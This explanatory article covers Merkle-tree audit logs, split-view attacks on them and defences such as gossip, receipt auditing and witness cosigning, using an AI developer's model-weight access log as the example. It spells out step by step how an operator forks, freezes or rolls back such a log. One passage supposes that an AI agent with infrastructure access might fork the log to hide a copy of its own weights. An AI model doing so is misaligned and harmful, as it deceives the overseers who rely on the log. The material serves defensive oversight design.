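# Split-view attacks and witness cosigning for privately operated audit logs

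## What is a tamper-evident log, and what can a reader check?

A tamper-evident log is a list of records that lets the people who rely on it detect whether its keeper has changed, removed or reordered a record after writing it. It does not prevent the keeper from doing so. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) considered it impractical to stop the holder of digital records from altering or destroying them, and aimed to guarantee detection instead. However, the keeper can show different versions of the log to different readers, which cryptographers call a split view, and the checks that each reader makes alone will pass. One remedy is to have independent parties, known as witnesses, also sign each new state of the log.

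Suppose an AI developer keeps a log with one entry for each time a person or program reads, copies or moves its model weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's consent or safeguards. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so the log may be the only trace of a theft. The developer is the log's operator, which means it runs the log and holds its signing key. The readers are the people who rely on the log's contents, such as a board director, an outside auditor or the developer's own security team.

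These readers have reasons not to take the developer's word for what the log contains. Crosby and Wallach were concerned with insiders whose high-level access lets them subvert the logging system, and the suspect in a weight theft may be such an insider. The company may also have a motive to alter the log. If it has assured customers or a government that its weights are safe, one entry can prove it wrong, and in an ordinary database an administrator can delete that entry in seconds.

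### Hashes, signatures and chains

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length, called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody has a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32-byte hashes. Anyone who has a file's hash can check a copy from any source by hashing the copy and comparing the two hashes. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) explains that a sender who announces a file's hash cannot later pass off a different file as the promised one. Hash functions can become insecure over time. SHA-1 was a reasonable choice in 1995, but by 2017 researchers had produced two different inputs with the same SHA-1 hash.

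To sign messages digitally, a signer keeps one key private and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message, and nobody without the private key can produce a signature that passes this check. A signature also lasts as evidence, because a signer who wants to disown it can claim little except that somebody stole the key.

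The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. Each record includes the hash of the record before it, so the newest hash depends on everything earlier. If the operator edits record 2, the hash stored in record 3 no longer matches. Correcting that hash changes record 3, so the hash in record 4 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. The final hash then differs from the one a reader saved last week. The drawback is that a reader has to process every record in between to connect last week's hash with today's. Crosby and Wallach wrote that proving a randomly chosen event is in a log of 80 million events might take an 800 MB trace with a classic hash chain, while their prototype, which arranged the hashes in a tree, needed 3 KB.

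### A tree over eight entries

Ralph Merkle introduced the tree of hashes that now bears his name in his 1979 doctoral thesis. Suppose the weight-access log holds these eight invented entries:

| Entry | Time | Who | What |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mon 08:14 | Service that answers users | Read the weights into memory |
| 2 | Mon 09:40 | Evaluation program | Read the weights |
| 3 | Mon 13:05 | Backup program | Copied the weights to a second data centre |
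| 4 | Mon 17:30 | Service that answers users | Read the weights into memory |
| 5 | Tue 08:12 | Service that answers users | Read the weights into memory |
| 6 | Tue 23:51 | An engineer's account | Copied the weights to outside storage |
| 7 | Wed 02:00 | Backup program | Copied the weights to a second data centre |
| 8 | Wed 08:15 | Service that answers users | Read the weights into memory |

The operator hashes each entry separately, which gives h1 to h8. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, so h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 together, and h34 is the hash of h3 and h4. It repeats this with the results until one value remains, the root hash.

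```
                     root
               /              \
           h1234              h5678
          /     \            /     \
        h12     h34        h56     h78
       /  \    /  \       /  \    /  \
      h1  h2  h3  h4     h5  h6  h7  h8
```

The root hash depends on every entry and on their order. Changing a single character in entry 6 changes h6, and therefore h56, h5678 and the root. The left half of the tree stays the same, and the short proofs below depend on that.

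The number of entries in a real log is rarely a power of two. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), a specification for public logs of website certificates, gives the usual rule, which is to split the list at the largest power of two smaller than its length, then apply the same rule to each part. Seven entries split into groups of four and three. The specification also requires the byte 0x00 in front of each entry before hashing, and 0x01 in front of each pair of hashes. Without these prefixes, someone could present the 64 bytes of h5 and h6 as an entry and show that the tree contained it.

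### Proving that an entry is in the tree

An auditor has the root hash of Wednesday's tree and the text of entry 6, and wants to know whether that entry is in the log. The operator sends an inclusion proof, which here consists of the hashes h5, h78 and h1234. The auditor then does the following.

1. Hash entry 6 to get h6.
2. Hash h5 and h6 together to get h56.
3. Hash h56 and h78 together to get h5678.
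4. Hash h1234 and h5678 together, and compare the result with the root.

If the two values agree, entry 6 is in the tree at position six. To fake the result, the operator would need a second input with the same hash somewhere along the path, and a sound hash function rules that out in practice. The auditor has seen the text of entry 6 but not of the other seven entries.

Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof, so a proof for n entries needs about log2(n) hashes, rounded up. Zhang (2026) built a log of this kind for the actions of AI agents on a user's own computer. The paper, *Right to History*, reports proofs of 448 bytes at 10,000 entries, which is the predicted 14 hashes of 32 bytes each. At ten million entries, a proof would need 24 hashes, or 768 bytes.

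### Proving that the past has not changed

A director receives the log's root hash on Monday, when the log holds four entries, and a new one on Wednesday, when it holds eight. She can use a consistency proof to check that Monday's four entries are still there, unaltered and in the same places. For growth from four entries to eight, the proof is a single hash, h5678. Monday's root is h1234, because four entries make a complete tree. She hashes h1234 together with h5678 and checks that the result equals Wednesday's root.

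If the operator had quietly rewritten entry 2 on Tuesday, the left half of Wednesday's tree would have a different top hash. The operator would then need a value that could be hashed with Monday's unchanged root to give Wednesday's root, and it has no practical way to find one.

The sizes seldom line up so neatly. From size 3 to size 8 the proof has four hashes: h3, h4, h12 and h5678. The director computes the old root from h12 and h3, because a three-entry tree joins those two hashes at its root. She computes the new root from the same two hashes plus h4 and h5678. If both results match the roots she holds, the new tree must begin with the old tree's entries. Laurie and colleagues give the upper limit for such a proof in a tree of n entries as log2(n), rounded up, plus one. For ten million entries the limit is 25 hashes, or 800 bytes, however many entries were added since the reader last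 checked.

A consistency proof contains only hashes, not log entries, so someone who isn't allowed to read the log can check that it has only grown without learning who opened which file. For the same reason, the director now knows from the proof that the log has kept everything it held on Monday, but not whether any of it was suspicious.

### What the operator signs

A root hash could have come from anyone, so the operator signs it. In the specification by Laurie and colleagues, a signed tree head contains an identifier for the log, the time, the number of entries, the root hash and the operator's signature over the tree's details. A newer format, *Transparency Log Checkpoints*, uses the name checkpoint for the same object and requires only three lines of text (the log's name, its size and its root hash), followed by the signature.

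By signing a checkpoint, the operator commits to the claim that the log at this size consists of exactly these entries in this order. The checkpoint format forbids the operator from signing a checkpoint that is inconsistent with one it signed before, and defines two checkpoints as inconsistent if nobody can construct a consistency proof between them. The format has no mechanism to stop an operator from breaking this rule, but an operator that does so leaves signed evidence.

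*Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* sets out, in a few lines of code, the routine a careful reader follows. The reader remembers the size and root hash of the last tree head it accepted. When it needs an entry newer than that, it asks for the latest tree head and a consistency proof from the old one to the new one, and replaces the old one only if the proof holds. Then it asks for an inclusion proof for the entry. If either check fails, it stops and raises an alarm. If the developer deletes entry 6 on Thursday, no later tree without it can pass the director's consistency check, because she holds Wednesday's tree head, which includes the entry.

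The signature does not show that the entries are true or complete. Crosby and Wallach trust the programs that submit events to behave correctly at the moment of submission, and promise only that nobody can hide or modify an event afterwards without detection. If the storage system that holds the weights never reports the engineer's copy, the log will be consistent but will omit the copy. Certificate Transparency has a partial solution that a developer could borrow. Its logs return a signed receipt for each submission, which commits the log to adding the entry within a set time, and a browser can refuse any certificate without one. Similarly, the system guarding the weights could refuse to release them until it has a receipt from the log. Somebody outside the developer would still have to establish that no other route to the weights exists, and cryptography is of little help with that.

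### Where the design comes from

Crosby and Wallach wrote for organisations that must keep records under financial, medical or privacy regulation. Earlier schemes for authenticated data mostly assumed that the author was honest, so readers could rely on the author's signature. Crosby and Wallach instead treated the logger as untrusted throughout, even though it is the log's only author and signs every version. Auditors check the logger's behaviour by demanding proofs, and the scheme needs at least one auditor whom nobody can corrupt.

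A large practical case arose on the web two years later. Browsers check that a site is genuine by its certificate, which a company called a certificate authority issues. In 2011 attackers compromised one of these companies, DigiNotar, and used it to issue fraudulent certificates. Domain owners had no dependable way to learn that somebody else held a certificate for their domain. That year, engineers at Google began work on Certificate Transparency, a system of public append-only logs in which anybody can look for certificates that should not exist. The first standard followed in 2013, and Chrome has required logging for all newly issued certificates since April 2018. The 2021 specification has seen little adoption, but it uses the same tree as the first. The approach has since spread to Go packages, and Lavagnino (2026), in *What Makes a Log Transparent?*, notes that it appeals to designers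 of software updates and of key distribution for large messaging systems. The developer site transparency.dev describes shared specifications that came out of this work, covering checkpoints, serving the tree and witnessing, which any new log can reuse.

Certificate Transparency also separates two jobs that ordinary audits tend to combine. A monitor reads the entries and looks for ones that should not be there. A bank's monitor, for example, looks for certificates in the bank's name that the bank never ordered, and a monitor of the weight-access log would question what the engineer was doing at 23:51 in entry 6. A witness need not read any entries. It keeps the last tree head it signed for a log and signs a new one only if the new one extends it. One organisation can do both jobs, but they require different access. Laurie and colleagues advise operators of certificate logs not to set any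 conditions on who may retrieve the data, so anyone can be a monitor. An AI developer is very unlikely to publish a list of who accesses its weights and when, so its monitors will be the few people it admits.

### What one reader cannot check

On Wednesday morning the director and the auditor each hold a signed tree head of size 8. Each has verified the operator's signature, a consistency proof from the tree head received on Monday, and inclusion proofs for the entries he or she asked about. These checks use only the reader's own tree heads and entries, so they can't show whether the operator gave someone else a different tree head. If the auditor's eight entries include the engineer's midnight copy and the director's eight show a routine backup in its place, neither will see an error.

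The designers knew from the start that a log could show different histories to different readers. Crosby and Wallach wanted auditors to collect the logger's commitments from several sources and demand proofs that they were consistent. Zhang lists this attack among the threats to the agent log, and leaves full defence to an outside comparison of root hashes that the software does not yet perform. Laurie and colleagues write that a misbehaving log can get around their auditing mechanisms by showing inconsistent views to different clients. They conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party, and leave remedies outside their specification.

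## How can an operator show different histories to different readers?

An operator can show readers different histories by building two trees, signing the head of each, and controlling which head each reader receives. A reader can verify the signature on the head it receives, but the signature doesn't show whether the operator also signed a different one.

Suppose the weight-access log has 1,000 entries, and both the security team and the board's auditor hold the signed tree head for that size. Somebody then copies the weights to storage outside the company without permission. The developer's leadership wants the security team to investigate without the board finding out, so the operator does the following.

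1. It builds a tree in which entry 1,001 records the unauthorised copy (the true tree).
2. It builds a tree from the same 1,000 entries in which entry 1,001 records a routine backup (the false tree).
3. It signs both tree heads. Both give the size as 1,001, but their root hashes differ.
4. It sends the head of the true tree to the security team and the head of the false tree to the auditor.

```
                      ┌─ 1,001: copy to outside storage ── 1,002 ── ...  security team
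entries 1 to 1,000 ───┤
                      └─ 1,001: routine backup ─────────── 1,002 ── ...  auditor
```

The security team's and the auditor's consistency checks both pass because each tree extends the same first 1,000 entries. The splitting rule divides those entries into six complete blocks, of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8 entries, and leaves entry 1,001 on its own. The consistency proof from size 1,000 to size 1,001 therefore has seven hashes, one for each block and one for the new entry. A reader computes the old root from the six block hashes and the new root from all seven. The security team and the auditor receive the same six block hashes but different hashes for entry 1,001. Each finds that the old root matches the tree head they already held and the new root matches the one they just received.

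The inclusion proofs also pass. For entry 1,001, the proof consists of the six block hashes, so the operator sends both readers the same proof. The security team combines it with the hash of the copy record and gets the root of the true tree. The auditor combines it with the hash of the backup record and gets the root of the false tree. For an older entry, such as entry 500, the proof has nine hashes from within the block of 512 and one that covers entries 513 to 1,001. Only that last hash differs between the two readers.

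Keeping two trees takes the operator almost no extra storage. They differ in the hash of entry 1,001 and in the hashes between it and the root, a total of seven hashes, or 224 bytes. The operator replaces the entry instead of leaving it out because an omission would give every later event a number one lower in the auditor's log than in the security team's, and somebody might notice.

A split view also defeats the safeguard of releasing the weights only against a receipt from the log. The storage system is then another reader of the log, so even if it demands an inclusion proof, the operator can give it one from a tree that contains the entry and show every human reader a tree that doesn't. *Witness* (2025), the documentation for a program that runs witnesses, describes the same attack on software downloads, in which users receive a list that includes malware while the people who verify the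 software receive a list of only good builds.

### Why the two trees can never rejoin

Suppose that a month later both trees have 1,050 entries and the operator wants to end the deception. Any tree that extends the true tree must have the copy record at position 1,001, and any tree that extends the false tree must have the backup record there. No tree can extend both unless the two records have the same hash. The operator can confess by adding the theft to the auditor's log as entry 1,051, but the auditor's entry 1,001 will still be the backup record, and no consistency proof will connect his tree head to the security team's.

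The operator must therefore always answer each reader from the same tree for as long as that reader keeps a tree head signed after the split. If it sends the auditor even one head from the true tree, the auditor's next consistency check fails.

*Building Secure File Systems out of Byzantine Storage* (Mazières and Shasha, 2002) defined fork consistency for shared files on a server that the users do not trust. Under fork consistency, if the server hides even one change by one user from another, those two users will never again see each other's changes. The paper proved that its file system, SUNDR, has this property whether or not the server follows the protocol.

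*Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)* (Li, Krohn and colleagues, 2004) explains the mechanism with a simplified version of the system. The server keeps an ordered list of every read and write, and each user signs their own operation together with the whole history before it. Before each operation, the user's software downloads the history and checks that it contains that user's last operation. If the server hides Alice's latest edit from Bob, Bob signs a history without the edit, while Alice has already signed one that includes it, so neither history is a continuation of the other. From then on, each user's software accepts only continuations of the history that user signed. The server cannot show Alice anything that Bob does later, because Bob's signature covers a history that lacks her edit.

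A developer could run its log software in a sealed part of a processor, which protects programs from the owner of the machine, but it would still need some outside check against split views. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) considers programs that run this way. In its model, a malicious server can still fork the clients' views, although it must then keep those views separate forever.

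However, the weight-access log gets only part of SUNDR's protection. SUNDR's users write to the files they read, so a fork cuts them off from each other's work, and colleagues on a shared project soon notice. Mazières's stated aim, in slides on the system, is for any failure of consistency to "cause all hell to break loose". Readers of a weight-access log write nothing in it. The entries come from the developer's own systems, and the operator can put identical entries into both trees from number 1,002 onwards. The auditor and the security team would then see the same events for years, with one exception, and neither would have missing work to ask about. Only the hashes would differ, and neither reader has a reason to look at the other's.

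A developer could recover some of the lost protection by having the log's readers write to it. If the auditor submitted a signed entry each week containing the last tree head he had accepted, the operator would have to either show that entry to the security team or withhold it. The team's software could detect that the head in the entry did not match its own tree, and withholding the entry would leave a gap where the team expected one.

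### Forks, frozen views and rollbacks

The 1,001-entry example is a permanent fork between two groups of readers, but the operator can split readers into more than two groups. *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018), a draft standard for exchanging information about certificate logs, calls this attack "partitioning". It notes that in the extreme case every client might see a different view and still be able to verify that its own view only grows.

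A fork is easier to manage when only one reader is shown the different history. In certificate logs, that reader is usually the victim. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues, 2015) describes an attacker who impersonates a website to one person and has the log show the fraudulent certificate only to that person, so nobody monitoring the log sees it. In a weight-access log, it is more likely that one outsider would receive a clean log while the people inside know the truth. If an auditor finishes the engagement and deletes his tree heads, the operator can safely discard the false tree and start the next auditor on the true one, or on another false one. An auditor who begins with no earlier tree head has to take the first one on trust, so a departing auditor should give his successor the last head he accepted.

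The operator can also freeze a reader's view by repeatedly giving the auditor the tree head of size 1,000 and telling him that nothing has happened since. His view is the beginning of the true log, so it is not a split view in the strict sense, and comparing it with other readers' views of that log reveals no contradiction. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (Hof and Carle, 2017) describes the equivalent for software updates, where an attacker keeps serving an old version with known weaknesses instead of the security fix. Li and colleagues explain why a reader alone cannot rule this out. If Alice changes a file and goes offline, and Bob doesn't know whether she was ever online, he can't tell that the server has discarded her change.

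Freezing the auditor's log is attractive to an operator because it postpones the decision whether to fork. If the theft becomes public, the operator can send the auditor the true entries and blame the delay on a slow server. If the theft stays secret, the operator can add the false entry to the auditor's log, which turns the freeze into a fork.

Some delay is acceptable even in well-run systems. Laurie and colleagues allow a certificate log to serve a tree head of any age up to its maximum merge delay, the time it has to add a new submission. They calculate that someone could use a fraudulent certificate for up to twice that delay before it became available for audit, or four hours with the two-hour limit that Google's first pilot logs used.

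Regular entries let a reader notice if the operator stops showing him new ones. Li and colleagues propose a "time stamp box", a machine that only updates one file every five seconds. If users can all see its latest update, they know that any split between their histories began within the last five seconds. A log of access to model weights already has a similar stream of entries, because the services that answer users read the weights all the time. If an auditor's copy of the log doesn't grow for a whole day, he should ask the operator why.

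A rollback usually follows a theft of the signing key. Suppose an intruder takes the key and copies the weights, which the log records as entry 1,001, and the log then grows to 1,200 entries. The intruder restores the log to 1,000 entries and lets it grow again without the incriminating one. Any reader who accepted a tree head between sizes 1,001 and 1,200 will see the next consistency check fail, but new readers and those who last looked at size 1,000 or earlier will notice nothing. The rollback therefore succeeds only if nobody looked in that interval. If the only reader is a director who checks the log once a quarter, a thief has up to three months to roll it back undetected.

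Key theft is more serious here than in SUNDR, where every user has a separate key. Li and colleagues found that a server with some users' stolen keys can alter anything those users are allowed to write, but everyone else's files remain fork consistent. A weight-access log uses a single operator key for all its entries. If that key is stolen, every tree head signed since the theft is in doubt, and readers depend on the operator to tell them when the theft happened.

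### What counts as proof

The auditor and the security team in the example both hold tree heads of size 1,001, with different root hashes and valid signatures from the operator. If they compare the two, the pair proves that the operator signed conflicting histories. Anyone with the operator's public key can check this quickly, without the operator's cooperation and without reading any log entries. In the protocol that Chuat and colleagues propose, anyone who receives such a pair may immediately stop trusting the log and pass the pair on.

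Hof and Carle summarise a formal analysis of transparency logs by Chase and Meiklejohn, who proved that for any violation there is evidence that identifies the culprit, and that fabricating such evidence is infeasible. A director with a grudge therefore could not frame management by forging a pair of tree heads.

Timestamps make possible a second kind of proof that an operator has misbehaved, also based on a pair of signed tree heads. Chuat and colleagues also check that a later tree head is never smaller than an earlier one. Suppose the operator signs a head of size 1,001 for the security team on Wednesday, then keeps the auditor at size 1,000 by signing that smaller head again on Thursday with a new timestamp. The two signed heads violate this rule. The newer checkpoint format does not require a timestamp, so a developer using it would have to add one to make this check possible.

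Heads of different sizes are weaker evidence. Suppose the auditor has a head of size 1,001 from the false tree and the security team has one of size 1,040 from the true tree. The heads alone don't contradict each other, because an honest log could have had one root hash at 1,001 entries and another at 1,040. They prove misconduct only if no valid consistency proof between them exists, and the readers have to ask the operator for that proof. The operator can't supply a valid one, but it can send nothing and report a technical fault. It can also send an invalid proof and later deny having sent it, because consistency proofs aren't signed.

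Chuat and colleagues conclude that in this situation there is "no tangible evidence" against the log. Their protocol therefore sends out only a warning, and each recipient must ask the log for the proof independently. This works fairly well on the web, where thousands of strangers can repeat the request and a log that answers none of them looks suspicious. A weight-access log might have only five readers, and the operator could give each of them a plausible reason for the delay.

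Two signed heads of the same size with different root hashes prove a split view, so an operator that knew this would avoid signing two heads of the same size. It could give the auditor only odd-sized heads and the security team only even-sized ones, and no pair of heads would then be enough to prove the split view.

A reader with the full list of entry hashes has a good defence, because it can calculate the log's root hash at any earlier size. Laurie and colleagues count it as proof of misbehaviour if a signed root hash does not match the root calculated from a copy of the log. The security team can confirm that its 1,040 entry hashes give the root it holds, then calculate the root at size 1,001. The result differs from the root in the auditor's signed head, so the two heads are as conclusive as two conflicting heads of the same size. Storage is no obstacle, since the hashes for ten million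 entries take up 320 MB. The developer and its auditor could also agree by contract that the operator signs its proofs, and that a request unanswered after a day counts as an audit finding.

Even the strongest pair proves only that somebody used the operator's key to sign two incompatible histories. The operator may reply that a thief had the key, or that its staff restored the log from an old backup after a crash and kept adding entries, which would produce the same evidence by accident. These explanations matter to a board deciding whom to dismiss, but less to a reader deciding whether to rely on the log, because under any of them somebody received a false history.

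### Who could do it

To create a split view, an attacker must be able to use the signing key, store a second tree, and control what each reader receives. If a protected device holds the key and signs whatever the log software submits, an attacker who controls that software can use the key without possessing it.

The developer's leadership can obtain all three by giving orders. It also has the clearest motive to deceive outsiders, to whom it may have promised that the weights are safe. But it needs help from the engineers who run the log, and any of them could tell the board about the second tree.

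An insider who administers the log needs no accomplices. Mazières begins his case for SUNDR by pointing out how many people can access data without needing to, including system administrators, contractors and the staff of hosting companies. Most have this access because somebody has to maintain the machines, and nobody decided that they should be able to rewrite the records.

An outside intruder can gain the same powers as an administrator. Li and colleagues cite the 2003 break-in at Debian, a free operating system. The attacker used an intercepted password and a flaw in the system's core software to take full control of the servers that held the project's source code. The administrators had to freeze development for several days while they assessed the damage.

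An AI agent with access to the developer's infrastructure also belongs on the list, although the literature on file servers was not written with such agents in mind. The weights in question might be the agent's own. If an agent has permission to deploy the log software, call the signing service and answer readers' requests, it can do everything a human administrator with those rights could do. The difficult part of a fork is maintaining it, because the operator must never answer a reader from the wrong tree, and software is better suited to that than a person.

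Who receives the false tree depends on the attacker. Leadership would show it to the board, the auditor or a regulator and show the security team the true one, as in the example. Any thief would want to deceive the security team first, and would show the true entry only to the storage system that requires it. If readers discover a split, who saw the false tree is a clue to who created it. Because the target varies, no single reader can be relied on to have the true tree.

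### Why a private log is easier to split

The operator of a public log has to deceive readers it often can't identify, and some of them may use copies of the log that other people run. Chuat and colleagues consider a government that controls both a log and all of the country's internet traffic. They think their protocol, if enough people use it, is very likely to expose even a split view by such a government, because one citizen only has to travel abroad with a laptop and connect to an unaffected server that supports the protocol.

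A weight-access log has perhaps a security team, an auditor and a few directors as readers. Each logs in by name, so the operator knows whom it is answering, and it delivers its answers through its own website, network or staff. A director who doubts what she sees on the company's portal has no other source to check it against.

Confidentiality keeps these readers from comparing what they have seen. The auditor has probably signed an agreement not to discuss the log's contents. A cautious lawyer may read that agreement as covering tree heads too, although a tree head reveals little more than the number of entries. The directors may not know who the other readers are.

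These readers also expect to see different things. A director may receive a summary, an auditor a sample of entries, and a regulator only the entries about one model, with employees' names removed. If the auditor says he saw nothing unusual in March but the security team remembers a bad week, both may assume that the relevant entry was not in his sample. *VCT* (2026), a design for verifiable records of conversations with language models, has a related problem that shared file systems do not have. Users of a chat service may legitimately branch a conversation into several versions, so the software has to distinguish those branches from forks that the server made.

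The operator of the weight-access log should keep a single tree for all readers. It can still give each reader a different selection of entries, provided that every selection comes with inclusion proofs against the same signed tree head. If it built a separate tree for each reader, for example to remove names before hashing, readers would have different root hashes for a legitimate reason, and comparing those hashes would no longer expose a dishonest one.

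## How can readers discover a split view by comparing or publishing tree heads?

Readers can discover a split view by exchanging the signed tree heads they have received and checking that no two conflict, which researchers call gossip. This suits a confidential log because a director and an auditor can compare tree heads without discussing any entries. Readers can also insist that the operator publish each head somewhere public that it does not control. Either way, they discover the split view only after the operator has signed the conflicting heads, whereas a witness makes the same comparison before readers accept a head.

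### Gossip on the web

Most gossip designs come from Certificate Transparency, where the readers are web browsers. A log issues a signed receipt, called a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), for each submitted certificate, and browsers receive SCTs along with the certificate when they visit a site. Nordberg and colleagues proposed three channels for comparing what browsers have seen.

In SCT Feedback, a browser saves the certificates and receipts it gets from a site and sends them back to that site on a later visit. Suppose an attacker uses a fraudulent certificate to intercept a bank customer's connection, and the log hides that certificate from the bank's monitor. When the customer next reaches the real bank, the browser sends it the certificate, and the bank finds one that it never ordered. The site also passes what it collects to auditors, who can ask the log to show the entry.

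In STH (signed tree head) Pollination, web servers act as pools where browsers leave the tree heads they hold and pick up heads left by other browsers. Auditors collect heads from the same pools. In a Trusted Auditor Relationship, the browser sends its receipts, certificates and tree heads directly to an auditor the user has chosen, so the auditor learns which sites the user visits.

Receipts are more sensitive than tree heads because each receipt belongs to one certificate, and so to one website. SCT Feedback returns a receipt only to the site it came from, so no one new learns of the visit. In the *AD Review* of the draft, a reviewer at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, still found a leak. A browser could collect a receipt in one place and later send it back from another without the user visiting the site, which would let the site link the two locations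 to the same person.

Tree heads can also identify people if a log signs a slightly different head for each request. For this reason, certificate logs may sign only a limited number of heads in a given period. An AI developer that gave each director a different head could find out which of them had shown one to an outsider. The rules of a weight-access log should therefore set a fixed schedule, such as one head an hour, and require that every reader get the same head.

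Chuat and colleagues built their protocols around tree heads for this reason. Their simpler protocol attaches the heads to ordinary encrypted web traffic.

1. The browser adds the largest tree head it holds to its request.
2. The web server adds the largest tree head it holds to its reply.
3. If the two sizes differ, each side asks the log for a consistency proof between them.
4. If the proof holds, each side keeps the larger head and discards the smaller one.

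Discarding the smaller head is safe because the larger one extends it, so it will conflict with any head that the smaller one would have conflicted with. The third step is weak because an attacker who watches traffic to the log can see who asks for extra proofs and avoid attacking them. In the other protocol, each message contains two tree heads and the consistency proof that connects them, so browsers that gossip need to contact the log little more often than browsers that do not. A recipient can also check the whole message on its own, so nobody can flood servers with bogus proofs. The team simulated both protocols using records of real internet traffic and wrote a working prototype. The design needs a fraction of both browsers and servers to take part, and assumes that participants will not tamper with the gossip software.

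*Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (Dahlberg, Pulls and colleagues, 2018) aims to protect people whose browsers do nothing to detect split views. In its scheme, routers and switches copy any tree head that passes through them unencrypted and send the copies to a separate machine called a challenger. The challenger periodically requests proof from the log that the copied heads are consistent with heads the challenger has fetched itself. It sends these requests by a route that cannot be connected with any particular router, so the log's operator cannot tell which version of the history the proof must match. An attacker must also be unable to tell whether a given router is copying heads, since otherwise the attacker would choose victims behind routers that are not.

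The team tested this requirement on two kinds of equipment at 10 gigabits per second. A programmable network card showed no measurable slowdown even when every packet contained a tree head. A Linux machine needed five processor cores to keep up. With one core, it slowed down above 2 gigabits per second, which an attacker could notice. To estimate how many people the scheme could protect, the team traced routes to two log services daily for 20 days from about 3,500 networks representing 40% of the IPv4 address space. They concluded that copying tree heads at a few well-connected networks would cover a significant share of internet users. But the scheme cannot help a victim whose entire connection the attacker controls, and it depends on browsers that fetch tree heads without encryption.

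### Why browsers check receipts instead

In 2018 Dahlberg and colleagues reported no widely deployed gossip mechanism. The working group behind the three-channel draft by Nordberg and colleagues had asked for experimental status because, according to the IETF's record, it needed more experience with the protocol to be confident in it. The draft has since expired.

Besides privacy, another obstacle was the lack of a channel for gossip. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, points out that browsers have no standard way to talk to one another and often sit behind home routers that block incoming connections. Earlier software relayed gossip through websites in a special web header, which is now deprecated. An attacker who intercepts a connection can also strip the gossip out of it.

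Websites also had little incentive to store and forward tree heads, because they would be running a service that mostly benefits other sites' visitors. It is unclear what a browser should do when it finds conflicting tree heads. According to the blog agwa.name (2018), by then it is too late to abort the connection, and most users would be baffled by an error message about a misbehaving log.

Chrome had planned for browsers to check the logs themselves. A design document by rsleevi and eranm (2015) proposed giving each browser fresh tree heads and letting it fetch inclusion proofs over DNS. Treitz found no major browser that does this today, so major browsers fetch no tree heads for routers to copy.

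Chrome compares receipts with Google's own copies of the logs instead. Stark and Thompson (2020) noted in *Opt-in SCT Auditing* that Chrome checked the signature on each receipt but not whether the log had added the certificate as promised. DeBlasio (2021) reported in *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing* that users with the browser's strongest protection setting were already sharing a sample of their receipts with Google, and proposed extending the checks to everyone who had not turned protection off.

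By 2023, Chrome was auditing a small proportion of connections even on the default setting, according to *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?* (DeBlasio, 2023). It does so through a lookup that many different certificates would match, so Google cannot tell which one the browser saw. In *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome* (Lehmkuhl, 2024), a Chrome engineer recalled a rate of one connection in 1,000 from the team's analysis of the lookup's privacy, but called the code the definitive source. Google was confident enough in the system to stop requiring, from April 2022, that every certificate appear in a log run by Google, according to *Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022).

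This arrangement catches a log that shows users one history and Google another. It protects large groups far better than individuals. According to Treitz, if Chrome audits each connection with probability p, the chance of catching at least one of n fraudulent connections is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At an audit rate of one in 1,000, an attacker who intercepts 1,000 connections has a 63% chance of being caught, while one who intercepts ten connections from a single dissident has about a 1% chance.

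A developer could use the same arrangement for its weights and audit every receipt, because weights are copied far less often than web connections are made. The storage system would send the auditor the receipt for each copy it released, by a route that the log's administrators do not control. He would check that every receipt has a matching entry in his own tree. In the earlier example, the storage system demanded an inclusion proof before it released the weights, and the operator answered from a tree that the auditor never saw. If the auditor had the receipt for entry 1,001, he would notice that his tree had a routine backup at that position. An administrator who controls only the log could not prevent this, but the developer's leadership could by ordering the storage team to withhold the receipt.

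### What a conflicting pair of heads cannot settle

Treitz also used Tamarin, a program that proves or refutes statements about security protocols, to test what each of these additions to Certificate Transparency achieves. In the model, cryptography is perfect and an attacker may control certificate authorities, logs and monitors. Under the definition used, a system is accountable if its evidence identifies every party that caused a violation and no others.

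Plain Certificate Transparency provides accountability for false certificates only if both the log and the monitor are honest. Otherwise, a corrupt log can hide a corrupt authority's false certificate from the monitor. With gossip, browsers send their tree heads to an honest monitor. If enough of them have checked that the certificates they saw are in the tree, the monitor can detect a split view and correctly blame the log, but gossip cannot prevent the split.

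However, gossip does not show whether the authority did anything wrong. In Treitz's counterexample, only the log is dishonest. It gives a browser a legitimate certificate with a valid inclusion proof, then shows the monitor a tree that lacks the certificate. The monitor sees that the trees conflict, but a tree head contains no certificates, so the monitor can't tell whether the missing one was fraudulent. Auditing receipts settles the question because the browser also sends the certificate. A dishonest monitor could still receive the evidence and ignore it, and Treitz sketches a remedy in which monitors sign their own receipts.

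In the weight-access log, the person who copied the weights corresponds to the certificate authority. Two conflicting tree heads don't show what that person did, so readers need the entries that differ.

Readers who hold the entry hashes of both trees can quickly find the first entry on which the trees differ. If the trees are the same size, readers compare the hashes of the left halves, then continue in the left half if the hashes differ and in the right half if they match. In a log of ten million entries, they reach the entry in at most 24 such steps. The developer's agreement with its readers should entitle them to see both versions of that entry whenever their tree heads conflict, because otherwise the developer could refuse on legal grounds to show them.

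### When every message passes through the suspect server

Comparing tree heads won't reveal a split view if the log's operator controls the channel used to exchange them. For example, if the director and the auditor exchange heads through the developer's email system, whoever forked the log may also be able to alter the emails so that each person receives a head matching the one they already have.

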